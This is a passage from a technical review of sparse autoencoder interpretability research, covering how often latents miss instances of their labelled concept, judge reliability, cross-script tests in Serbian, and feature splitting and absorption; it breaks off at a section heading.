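Filtering and writing can give very different answers about the same latent without either being wrong. Suppose that a concept has several kinds of instance. Let *w*ᵢ be the share of natural instances that are of kind *i*, *g*ᵢ the share of the written passages that are, and *s*ᵢ the latent's sensitivity to that kind. Then

$$\text{sensitivity on filtered text} = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \text{sensitivity on written text} = \sum_i g_i s_i$$

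For example, a latent for brain sciences might respond mainly to popular accounts of how the brain works. The passages that activate it most strongly would then be popular accounts, and so would most passages modelled on them. The numbers below are invented.

| Kind of passage | Share of natural instances | Share of written passages | Latent's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular accounts of the brain | 20% | 95% | 0.95 |
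| Cell biology of nerves | 50% | 5% | 0.10 |
| Psychology experiments | 30% | 0% | 0.10 |

The latent's sensitivity is 0.27 on filtered text and 0.91 on written text. The first number is the right one for someone who wants to find discussions of neuroscience. The second shows that the latent responds reliably to passages like its top examples. Together, they suggest that the latent is consistent but its label is too broad.

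This probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. Turner and colleagues found distinct groups among their snippets, as the example assumes. But the studies also used different models and latents. Turner and colleagues tested three latents with very broad labels, while Tian and colleagues tested thousands and filtered out those that need a long context. Neither team ran both tests on the same latents, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the method.

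Broad concepts may also depend more on the meaning of a whole passage than on any one word. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether autoencoders detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Words such as "wait" often but not always signal this. When the researchers removed these words, two ordinary autoencoders, which process one token at a time, detected less than 5 per cent of instances. An autoencoder trained on activations averaged over longer stretches of text detected 66 per cent.

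If all the top examples of a backtracking latent contain "wait", test passages modelled on them will contain it too, and the latent will do well. Text filtered by a language model would also include passages where people change their minds in other words, as long as the model recognises those passages.

Puri and colleagues come closest to testing the same latents on both written passages and ordinary text. They calculated clarity and also "responsiveness", for which a model rates how strongly passages of ordinary text express the concept. They found a group of latents with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness, including one for the phrase "under someone's belt". Passages written about belts don't activate this latent, but the ordinary passages that do activate it contain the word "belt", so the model rates them as expressing the concept.

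However, Puri and colleagues chose the passages by how strongly they activate the latent. A latent with high responsiveness could therefore still have low sensitivity in ordinary text, missing many instances of its concept.

Filtering existing text keeps its natural proportions, so it is the better way to estimate how much a latent will miss in use. However, each concept needs its own ratings of the whole sample. Rating 160,000 snippets for every latent in a dictionary of a million would take 160 billion ratings. Writing new passages takes one request per latent, so it suits comparisons between whole autoencoders.

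Rare concepts are also easier to test with passages written by a language model than with passages it finds by filtering existing text. The method still needs enough examples that activate the unit, but researchers can find these by running the model and autoencoder over more text, without anyone judging what the text is about. For a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge, a keyword search could reduce the amount of text to filter, but it would miss passages that describe the bridge without naming it.

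### How reliable the judges are

Before the main experiment, Turner and colleagues had several versions of Claude rate the same snippets. The versions' ratings rarely differed by more than 2 points, although Claude 3 Haiku tended to give more extreme scores than the others. The researchers also checked some of the ratings themselves and found them reassuring.

These checks have two weaknesses. The snippets all came from text that activated the latent, where the concept is usually present, whereas most of the text a filter processes doesn't contain the concept. Versions of Claude may also make the same mistakes because the same company trained them all, so a judge from another company would have been a stronger check.

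High agreement between judges can be almost meaningless when a concept is rare. Two judges who each picked 1 per cent of snippets at random would agree on about 98 per cent of them, because both would reject nearly everything. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that raw agreement between language models rating the safety of other models' answers was much higher than agreement corrected for chance, especially where one category dominated. Individual judges were also reasonably consistent across repeated ratings but still disagreed with each other, so getting the same rating again from one model does not show that the rating is right.

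Puri and colleagues found the same effect when they compared judges. GPT-4o rated whether a concept was not expressed, partly expressed or clearly expressed in a passage, for about 288,000 pairs of passage and concept, and the researchers measured how often other models gave the same rating.

| Judge | Not expressed | Partly expressed | Clearly expressed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4% | 44.8% | 79.3% | 88.6% |
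| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.7% | 31.5% | 92.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0% | 14.6% | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.4% | 9.9% | 70.3% | 72.2% |

An overall agreement of 88.6 per cent is only 4.1 points higher than a program would get by always answering "not expressed", which GPT-4o chose 84.5 per cent of the time. Such a program would beat both of the smaller Llama models. The larger models are clearly better, but even they often disagree with GPT-4o about partial cases, which Puri and colleagues leave out of their scores.

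The first column matters most for filtering. GPT-4o mini disagreed with GPT-4o on 6.6 per cent of the passages without the concept. Suppose it rated only a tenth of the passages they disagreed on as clearly expressing the concept, and the concept occurs in one passage in 1,000. In a million passages, it would find 793 of the 1,000 real instances and add about 6,600 false ones. Only 11 per cent of the test set would contain the concept, so a perfect latent would appear to miss the other 89 per cent.

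Turner and colleagues used a stronger judge than this and kept only snippets that scored 9 or more, which should remove many false positives. The examples they published are also not random errors. But without an estimate of how many of the selected snippets were correct, their test can't measure sensitivity precisely.

Judges can also make the scores of individual latents unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated four common interpretability tests, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if each latent always gets the same score and about 0 if the differences between latents are no more than noise. The most stable test was detection, in which a model uses a latent's label to pick out the passages that activate it. But when only the random draw of examples changed,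 detection's intraclass correlation was 0.18 for one language model and 0.07 for another.

Average scores were much steadier than individual ones. On the smaller model, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. This suggests that Tian and colleagues' averages for whole autoencoders are more reliable than their scores for single latents, which depend on ten passages from one request. They also used an automated interpretability score to choose their 1,347 "interpretable" latents, so some of those with low sensitivity might not have counted as interpretable with another draw of examples.

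Even a steady average depends on the test passages. Huang, Jiang and colleagues measured the same trained autoencoders on two sets of paraphrases, and the average sensitivity of rare latents was 0.585 on one and 0.467 on the other. That difference is nearly as large as the effect of raising *k* from 32 to 128. Researchers who want to compare autoencoders across studies should therefore use the same passages.

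Labelling documents with a language model is expensive, and the labels can depend on how the prompt is worded. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore used latents to label documents instead, in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. To find out how Grok-4's answers differed from those of nine other models, they looked for latents that were active in more of Grok-4's answers than the others'. A language model then turned these differences into hypotheses, and a judge checked each one. The judge confirmed, for example, that Grok-4 more often asks users for missing details. Finding the hypotheses this way took two to eight times fewer tokens than using language models alone.

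The judge in this procedure can correct false alarms but not misses. It rates every answer for the properties already identified from the latents, so it can reject a difference that isn't real. But if the relevant latents fail to activate on most instances of another property, a real difference in that property may never become a hypothesis, and the judge won't rate the answers for it.

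## Whether a unit follows its concept across scripts, languages and wording

Sensitivity is an average over all instances in a test set, so it can be high even when a unit misses every instance of one kind. Suppose a researcher tests an earthquake latent on 1,000 passages about earthquakes. The counts below are invented.

| Passages | Instances | Active on | Sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
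| English | 900 | 855 | 0.95 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Russian | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.65–0.83 |
| Serbian in Cyrillic script | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0–0.16 |
| All | 1,000 | 915 | 0.92 | 0.90–0.93 |

The overall figure of 0.92 looks good, although the latent missed every Serbian passage. Missing every instance in a group that makes up 2 per cent of the total lowers the average by at most 0.02.

A study should therefore give the number of instances and hits for each group, so that readers can calculate the average for their own mix of text. Researchers should choose the groups before they see the results, because if they try enough groups, one will show low sensitivity by chance. They may need extra instances from rare groups, since 20 passages can't rule out a sensitivity of 0.16. The overall figure should still weight each group by its natural share.

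Groups can also differ in difficulty. For example, the Serbian passages might mention earthquakes only in passing. Testing the same passages in every language largely removes this problem.

### The same sentence in two scripts

Serbian speakers write their language in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and simple rules convert one into the other with almost no loss. "Aerodrom" and "аеродром" are the same word for "airport". A researcher can therefore switch the script of a sentence without changing its wording or meaning.

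Karne's *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) used this to test five of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The test set had 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and both Serbian scripts. Karne's larger study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), used 300 sentences, with professional translations into Serbian and Russian and paraphrases checked by native speakers. It focused on the 27-billion-parameter model and covered every layer, using autoencoders with 16,384 latents instead of the 65,536 in the first study.

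Both studies recorded which latents were active on the last token of each sentence. They compared pairs of sentences by Jaccard similarity, the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on at least one.

| Pair of sentences | *One Language, Two Scripts*, average of five models | *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence in both Serbian scripts | 0.58 | 0.73 |
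| English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Same sentence in Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | not tested | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | not tested | 0.39 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.28 | not reported |
| Unrelated sentences in English and another language | 0.19 (Serbian) | 0.13 (Russian) |

If two sentences activate the same number of latents and their similarity is J, a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of the latents active on one sentence is also active on the other. A similarity of 0.73 therefore means that 84 per cent are shared, and a similarity of 0.13 means that 23 per cent are shared.

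The studies found overall that changing a sentence's script affects its latents less than paraphrasing it. In the first study, this was true on average but not in the smallest model, where the same sentence in two scripts had a similarity of 0.50 and a Serbian sentence and its paraphrase in the same script had a similarity of about 0.6. In the largest model, these similarities were 0.65 and about 0.5. Larger models also separated related from unrelated sentences better. The similarity of unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts fell from about 0.42 in the smallest model to 0.21 in the largest.

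The two papers disagree about how common Serbian's Latin and Cyrillic scripts are and how much their token counts differ. The first paper treats the scripts as about equally common and reports a difference of only one or two tokens per sentence. The second cites an estimate that usage is about 70 per cent Latin and reports an average of 5.4 more tokens per sentence in Cyrillic. The disagreement about usage matters because Karne suggests that the model saw less Cyrillic in training and that latents work less well in Cyrillic as a result.

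### Testing the labels in Serbian

The second study also tested individual latents, because a high overlap between two sets of latents does not show that any particular latent follows its label. For each sentence, Karne looked up the Neuronpedia labels, written by Claude Sonnet, of the latents that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Karne discarded the latents whose labels described a language or a form of writing rather than a topic, then checked whether the remaining latents were active on other versions of the same sentence.

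The next table gives the percentage of cases in which they were not. Each layer had between 1,072 and 2,236 latent-sentence pairs.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic misses divided by Latin misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 | 1.17 |
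| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the latents missed Serbian about four times as often as the English paraphrase. This comparison favours English, because every latent had already been active on the English original, so Karne treats the size of the Serbian shortfall as an upper limit. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is fairer, because neither was used to choose the latents. At layer 53, the latents missed Cyrillic more often than Latin script, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.23 to 1.48 for the ratio. The interval included 1 only at layer 16. Labels written by a second language model gave almost the same ratios, and Cyrillic did worse in every group of topics.

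A latent can fail to activate on a sentence in either Serbian script. One labeled "airport" was active on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about Timbuktu's airport, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. Another, labeled "ceremony", was inactive only on the Serbian Latin version of a sentence about people in Rome watching a ceremony on large screens.

The ratio between the scripts was higher in larger models, but this is misleading. The next table gives the results for the deepest layer tested in each model, using the second set of labels.

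| Model | Misses in Latin | Misses in Cyrillic | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 49.4% | 58.2% | 1.18 | 8.8 |
| 12 billion | 27.9% | 37.3% | 1.33 | 9.4 |
| 27 billion | 22.3% | 30.3% | 1.36 | 8.0 |

The ratio rises mainly because the larger models miss fewer Latin sentences, while the difference between the miss rates stays at 8 or 9 points. Subgroup results should therefore include the miss rates as well as their ratio.

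Reading only the last token may also account for some misses. A latent could be active on the word "airport" and inactive by the end of the sentence. Cyrillic sentences have more tokens, so the important word tends to be further from the end. Karne found only a weak correlation (−0.17) between the extra tokens and the overlap of the two scripts' latents, but did not check whether the extra tokens correlated with the labelled latents' misses.

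Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found a much larger effect of script. They compared the units associated with Hindi and other languages in their usual scripts with the units associated with the same text in Latin letters. The similarity between the two sets of units was usually below 0.3, even though the larger models could translate the converted text fairly well. But Verma and colleagues selected units for being active mainly in one language, so many of them may detect the script itself. Such units, like the Arabic script latent, should be inactive in other scripts. Latin-script Hindi is also probably rarer in training data than either form of Serbian.

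### Answerable questions in different datasets

Some concepts take very different forms from one task to another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents that detect answerable questions in one dataset also do so in others. They used a Gemma 2 model and autoencoders with about 131,000 latents at two layers.

The team selected latents on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions, some of which the passage does not answer. They fitted a cutoff for each latent and trained linear probes on the same examples. They then tested both on four other datasets, without refitting:

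- IDK, which has reading questions similar to SQuAD's
- BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage
- equations, some of which contain an undefined variable
- questions about the age of a named person, who was either a famous actor or invented

On new SQuAD examples, the best latents had an accuracy of about 0.8, and the probes about 0.9. In a balanced dataset, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and one minus the false-alarm rate, so a latent that is active on answerable questions must have a sensitivity of at least 0.6 to reach an accuracy of 0.8.

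Results on the other datasets were uneven. At the deeper layer, several latents and the probe did well on the equations. A few latents matched the probe on IDK, and a few did well on the questions about actors, where the probe did badly. The latents selected on SQuAD did poorly on BoolQ. A later version of the paper describes the latents' performance on new datasets as ranging from almost random to better than the probes. The probes were also unreliable, because their results depended heavily on which SQuAD examples the team trained them on.

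Each dataset had a latent with an accuracy above 0.8, but it was often not one the team had found using SQuAD. Combining up to five latents improved the results on SQuAD, but on the other datasets combinations generally did not do much better than the best single latent. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the usual way of searching for latents can fail even when good ones exist.

This is good evidence that a latent can succeed on one dataset without detecting answerability in general. It is weaker evidence that latents miss answerable questions. An accuracy near 0.5 could mean that a latent missed nearly all of them, or that it was active on nearly every question. The latent might also separate answerable from unanswerable questions, but at a different cutoff from the one fitted on SQuAD. Reporting sensitivity, the false-alarm rate and AUC for each dataset would distinguish these cases.

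### Small changes to the input

Heindrich and colleagues also reworded the instructions around the SQuAD questions in five ways, which had little effect on the latents or the probes. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) tested 27 autoencoders and found that adding irrelevant context or changing the format around a request consistently shifted latents more than small edits to words or punctuation.

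Adding even one word to a sentence can turn off many latents. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) recorded the latents active on a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel", then added up to five compatible adjectives, such as "yellow". Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the noun's original latents became inactive, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. A latent for shovels should stay active for a yellow shovel. But they did not test whether each lost latent's label still applied, so the losses cannot all be counted as misses.

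The GPT-2 study by Huang, Jiang and colleagues shows that losses under paraphrase are concentrated in some latents. Latents active on at least half of all inputs had a sensitivity of at least 0.956 at both ends of the study's main comparison, while the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585. An average over all activations would mostly reflect the common latents, so the subgroup problem also occurs among units.

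Many of the latents lost after paraphrasing had only just ranked among the *k* highest that a TopK autoencoder keeps. Paraphrasing turned off 94.1 per cent of activations in the group closest to the cutoff and 0.6 per cent in the group furthest from it. In one case, a paraphrase that kept the sentence's meaning moved a latent from 128th, the last rank kept, to 155th.

Changes designed to mislead an autoencoder do more damage than ordinary rewording. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) searched for tiny input changes that alter which concepts the latents appear to show. They succeeded in most of the settings they tested, without much effect on the language model's own activations. The result doesn't measure how often latents miss their concept in ordinary text, because the changes were deliberate, but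 it matters for monitoring, where a user may be trying to avoid detection.

### A wrong label or an insensitive unit

The latent labeled "airport" might detect airports, but unreliably in Cyrillic. Or it might detect something narrower, such as airports in the forms of writing that the model saw most often. In the second case, the latent works correctly and its label is too broad. Huang, Jiang and colleagues similarly point out that some rare latents may respond to particular words or grammar, in which case they should become inactive when a paraphrase changes the wording.

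A label can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to script. Karne read 60 of the Serbian misses and judged that 92 per cent of the labels at least partly fitted the latent's top examples, but that the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58 per cent of the missed sentences. In one published example, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" missed the Serbian Cyrillic version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. The latent was active on the English and Russian versions, which is better evidence against the label than its inactivity on the Serbian one.

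Only one person made these judgements, knowing which script the latent had missed, and Karne did not check the hits in the same way. The miss rates are therefore hard to correct. If the concept was present in 58 per cent of the Cyrillic misses at layer 53 and in 90 per cent of the hits, the latents would have missed 25 per cent of real instances instead of 35 per cent. Absent concepts can't explain the difference between the scripts, though, because a concept absent from a sentence is absent in both scripts.

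Testing each latent on many more sentences would help show whether a unit is insensitive or its concept is narrower than its label. If the airport latent is active on 48 of 50 airport sentences in Latin script and on none in Cyrillic, a label that excludes Cyrillic describes it better. If it misses a third of the Cyrillic sentences with no apparent pattern, no simple change to the label will help. The existing data has only about 2.5 sentences per latent at layer 53, so it can't show whether the average comes from a third of the latents missing every Cyrillic sentence or from all of them missing a third.

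The encoder's sum before the cutoff can help show whether the latent is not sensitive enough or represents a narrower concept. If the sum is reliably higher for Cyrillic sentences about airports than for other Cyrillic sentences, but stays below the cutoff, the latent responds to airports in Cyrillic but is not sensitive enough. If the sum is no higher, the narrower concept is more likely. Bolik and colleagues examined these sums for latents that had been active on the noun or its adjectives in earlier layers. About 80 per cent had a sum near zero at the noun, and few had a strongly negative one, so the added adjective had rarely pushed the sum far below zero. However, "near zero" included everything up to the cutoff, so the result does not distinguish latents that almost reached the cutoff from those that did not respond at all.

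Researchers should also check whether the model represents the concept in Cyrillic, for example by training a linear probe on Latin-script sentences and testing it on the Cyrillic versions. If the probe works, another latent may be active on the sentences that the airport latent misses. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that many latents can fit the same description, so there may be several "airport" latents. If one of them is active mainly in Cyrillic, the latents probably divide the concept by script, and each needs a narrower label. Karne did not examine which other latents were active when a latent missed its concept.

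A latent's effect on the model's output provides further evidence. Puri and colleagues measure this effect by changing a latent's activation while the model writes, then having another model rate whether the text contains more of the labelled concept. Researchers could repeat the test with Cyrillic prompts. If strengthening the airport latent makes the model write about airports in Cyrillic, the latent can influence a wider range of text than the text that activates it. The label "airport" would then describe the latent's effect on the output well, but would be a poor guide to when the latent is active.

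## Why units miss instances of their concept

Most of the evidence on why units miss instances of their concept comes from sparse autoencoders. When a unit misses an instance, other units may carry the information, the autoencoder may have lost it, or the model may never have had it.

### Feature splitting

Feature splitting, as with the three base64 latents, limits each latent's sensitivity to the whole concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in a published autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. Latent 7112 is active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". If 70 per cent of these tokens were lowercase, latent 7112 could have a sensitivity of at most 0.7 to "starts with L", even if it never missed a lowercase "l". Using both latents would recover every instance.

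Splitting also happens when a concept needs more than one direction. A latent has only one, so its contribution can vary only in strength. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) studies concepts that vary in more ways. In the language model Mistral-7B, the activations for the twelve months form a ring, and moving an activation around the ring changes the model's predictions about the calendar.

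A ring needs two dimensions, so one latent cannot reproduce it. Suppose that only one latent may be active at a time and that the error must stay below 10 per cent of the ring's radius. Covering the whole ring then takes 32 latents, each responsible for a short arc. Halving the permitted error raises the number to 63. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general lower bound on the number of directions *N*:

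$$N \ge C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

Here *d* is the number of dimensions the concept needs, *k* is the number of latents that can be active on it at once (fewer than *d*), *t* is the size of the activation, ε is the allowed error, and *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on ε. If *k* is at least *d*, *d* directions are enough and the concept doesn't have to split. A strict limit on how many latents can be active therefore makes splitting more likely.

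Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents from an autoencoder for Mistral-7B because they responded to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28 per cent of the set's total activation on those names. A latent from such a set could easily be labelled "months" and still be inactive on most month names.

### How absorption works

When different latents respond to the uppercase and lowercase instances of a concept, the instances each latent misses follow an obvious rule, but in feature absorption they look arbitrary.

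An autoencoder might have one latent for the general concept "starts with S" and another for the specific concept "the word *short*". Both concepts apply to "short", so representing them separately would require both latents to be active. But if the direction of the "short" latent includes some of the "starts with S" direction, the "short" latent can reconstruct the model's activation equally well by itself. The "starts with S" latent can then stay at zero, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

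Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case. Let **f**₁ and **f**₂ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, giving the directions of the general and specific concepts respectively. The number δ sets the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General | **f**₁ − δ**f**₂ | **f**₁ |
| Specific | **f**₂ | **f**₂ + δ**f**₁ |

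If only the general concept is present, the input is **f**₁ and the two activations are 1 and 0. If both are present, the input is **f**₁ + **f**₂, and the activations are 1 − δ and 1. The decoder then returns

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{f}_1 + (\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{f}_1) = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of δ. The average sum of the activations, which the training penalises, is

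$$P(\text{general only}) + (2-\delta)\,P(\text{both})$$

This is lowest when δ is 1, so training should push towards complete absorption.

The proof compares only autoencoders of this form. It also lets the specific latent's direction grow longer than 1, so it understates the activation that absorption requires in the many autoencoders that fix the length at 1. In those, the specific latent would need an activation of √2, or about 1.41, to supply both concepts. That is still less than the total of 2 for separate latents, so the conclusion holds.

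The team then trained a real autoencoder with four latents on artificial data containing four concepts, each with its own direction in a 50-dimensional space. One concept was present in 25 per cent of inputs and the others in 5 per cent each. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one latent for each. The team then changed the data so that one of the 5 per cent concepts occurred only when the 25 per cent concept was also present. The latent for the 25 per cent concept stopped responding whenever that rarer concept was present.

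The general latent was therefore active on 20 of every 25 instances, a sensitivity of 80 per cent, while its precision stayed at 100 per cent. If there were four specific concepts that never occurred together, each covering 5 per cent of the inputs, and all four were absorbed, sensitivity would fall to 20 per cent.

Absorption can also be partial. In another version of the experiment, the strength of the general concept varied from input to input. A single latent with a fixed direction cannot adjust the proportions of two concepts, so the general latent sometimes also activated and supplied the rest of the general concept.

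| Strength of general concept | Strength of specific concept | General latent's activation | Specific latent's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

Only the last row is a miss with a threshold of zero, but the last three rows are misses with a threshold of 0.5. A study that counts any activation above zero as a hit can therefore overlook a lot of absorption.

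The effect can occur even when the specific concept doesn't always imply the general one. When Chanin and colleagues let the specific concept occur without the general one in 5 per cent of its instances, the general latent's activation on inputs with both concepts was 0.67 instead of 1. The effect was much weaker in this case and caused no misses at a threshold of zero.

### The first-letter test

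To look for absorption in real language models, the team needed a general concept that contained many specific ones and could be labeled reliably, so they chose the first letter of a token. A language model has to learn how tokens are spelled during training, because it receives each one as an item from a list rather than as a string of letters. Each prompt gave a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. The team recorded the model's activations on the new word.

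Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter on 80 per cent of the tokens and tested it on the remaining 20 per cent. They used probes because a simple rule can identify the first letter of any token without error but can't show whether the model has that information. If the probe detects an S in the model's activations while the latent for S is inactive, the information was available and the latent did not respond to it.

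The probe also provides a direction for "starts with S", so we can check how much of that direction each latent supplies. But the absorption test excludes tokens the probe gets wrong. These may well be the tokens whose spelling the model represents most weakly, so anyone using the latent as a detector would still need its miss rate on all tokens.

For each letter, the researchers picked the latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe. They did this for every published Gemma 2 2B autoencoder that reads the residual stream and has about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. None of these autoencoders matched the probes' F1.

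In one autoencoder at layer 3, with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looked like a good detector of "starts with S". Its F1 was 0.81, so its sensitivity was at least 0.68. But it was inactive on the token "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", was active instead.

Latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity. A value of 1 would mean the same direction, and 0 a right angle. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 typically is on its own tokens, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Someone searching for latents closely aligned with the probe could easily have ignored it.

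To find out whether the model used this information, the researchers set latents to zero and measured the change in the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. Removing latent 1085 had a far larger effect than removing any other latent. That alone doesn't prove absorption, since the latent also carries information about the word itself, which the model might have needed to spell it. The researchers therefore left in place the part of latent 1085's contribution that lay along the probe's direction and removed only the rest. The effect was no longer significant, so the model's answer had depended on the "starts with S" part.

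Absorption is a convincing explanation for "short", because it accounts for both why one latent doesn't activate and what the other does in its place. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including ones they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They rightly call it a partial explanation of low sensitivity, because no single latent takes over in some of the misses in the first-letter test.

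### The trade-off set by L0

Across the Gemma autoencoders, first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low sensitivity when L0 was low, and the reverse when L0 was high. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but results varied so much between letters that Chanin and colleagues warn against treating any value as the best.

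Absorption explains part of the trade-off, since a lower L0 puts more pressure on general latents to stay inactive. Some of it also follows from Bayes' rule, which makes sensitivity divided by precision equal to P(active) divided by P(concept).

Suppose every latent in a dictionary has its own concept, and add up the counts for all of them. The average number of active latents is L0. Let *K* be the average number of these concepts present in an input. Then, for the pooled counts,

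$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{L_0}{K}$$

If an average of *K* = 50 concepts are present and L0 is 25, sensitivity cannot exceed 0.5, even if every activation is correct. If L0 is 100, precision cannot exceed 0.5. Setting L0 equal to *K* makes sensitivity and precision equal, but both can still be low.

The formula is only a guide, because nobody knows *K* for a real language model and several latents often share one concept. It still shows why raising L0 is a poor way to reduce misses: once L0 exceeds *K*, some activations must be false alarms. The first-letter results agree with Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity rises with L0, but not with the GPT-2 study, which measured whether latents stay active under paraphrase.

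### A test with known concepts

Poor results on a language model could always be due to the choice of concept, since the model might not represent "starts with S" as a single direction, or might divide words up differently. *SynthSAEBench* rules this out by generating the activations from a known list of 16,384 concepts, each with one direction in a space of 768 dimensions. An input contains 34 of these concepts on average. Two thirds of the concepts belong to hierarchies in which a specific concept can occur only when its parent does, which creates the conditions for absorption. Some concepts also tend to occur together.

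The benchmark results cover five autoencoder designs, each with 4,096 latents and trained at L0 values from 15 to 45. Each latent's F1 was calculated against the concept with the closest direction. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best average F1, about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels on the same kind of activations averaged 0.974, with a sensitivity of 0.968 and a precision of 0.980. As in the language models, a higher L0 raised the autoencoders' sensitivity and lowered their precision.

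The probes show that a linear classifier could read the information. The autoencoders therefore fell short because of their design, size or training, not because the concepts were unsuitable targets. This is a strong argument against attributing every failure to how language models represent concepts.

The comparison isn't perfectly even. The probes covered the 4,096 most frequent concepts, while the autoencoders' score is an average over latents. Two latents can therefore match the same concept, and a concept with no latent doesn't lower the score. The autoencoders also had only a quarter as many latents as there were concepts, which makes a latent more likely to mix several concepts. The benchmark's creators made them too small on purpose, because they believe autoencoders for language models are always too small as well. A larger dictionary might close some of the gap between 0.88 and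 0.974, but it would also add more specific latents, creating more opportunities for absorption.

The experiments suggest that units also miss instances because some are weak. When the strength of each concept varied more, F1 fell for every design. The directions of 16,384 concepts cannot all be at right angles in 768 dimensions, so each concept slightly affects the readings of others, and a weak instance is hard to distinguish from this noise.

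A synthetic model cannot show how much each of these causes matters in a real one. *SynthSAEBench* relies on guesses about how many concepts there are, how strongly they are correlated and how deep the hierarchies go. It also assumes that every concept is a single direction, which the ring of months contradicts. Its concepts are known exactly, whereas someone has to label the latents of a language model's autoencoder and may label them wrongly. The benchmark therefore shows that an autoencoder can miss many instances of a valid concept, but not that the dictionary is to blame when a latent labelled "airport" is inactive on a sentence about an airport.

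### Testing groups of latents

If a latent misses an instance, the next step is to check whether other latents carry the information. In k-sparse probing, which Gurnee and colleagues used on neurons, researchers train a classifier on only the *k* units most useful for recognising a concept, then increase *k* and measure how much the score improves. Comparing this score with that of a probe on the model's full activations helps to distinguish the possible causes of the miss.

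| Best single latent | Group of latents | Probe on the model's activations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| poor | good | good | several latents share the concept |
| poor | poor | good | the autoencoder lost the information, or spread it over more latents than the group contains |
| poor | poor | poor | the model doesn't represent the concept in a form that a linear probe can read |

For the letter L in the autoencoder described above, F1 rose when Chanin and colleagues used two latents instead of one, because the second latent covered the other letter case. For N, F1 hardly changed. They count a gain of more than 0.03 as a split, a cutoff they chose after looking at examples like L, where the gain was between 0.05 and 0.1.

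Group tests are good at finding a concept that has split into a few large pieces, like the complementary Arabic latents, but poor at finding absorption. A latent for the word "short" covers only a few of the tokens that start with S. If it covered 5 out of 2,000, adding it to the group would raise sensitivity by 0.0025, far below the cutoff. If hundreds of latents each covered one word, a group of 10 or 15 would still miss most of the absorbed instances, and the information would wrongly appear to be lost.

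A better check for lost information is to run the probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction, which adds up the contributions of all its latents. In the toy model with complete absorption, the reconstruction was perfect, so a probe would find every instance of the general concept there, even though the autoencoder had moved some of that information to unexpected latents.

A high group score also doesn't mean that the latents detect the concept by themselves, because the classifier needs labels to choose and weight them.

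### Measuring absorption directly

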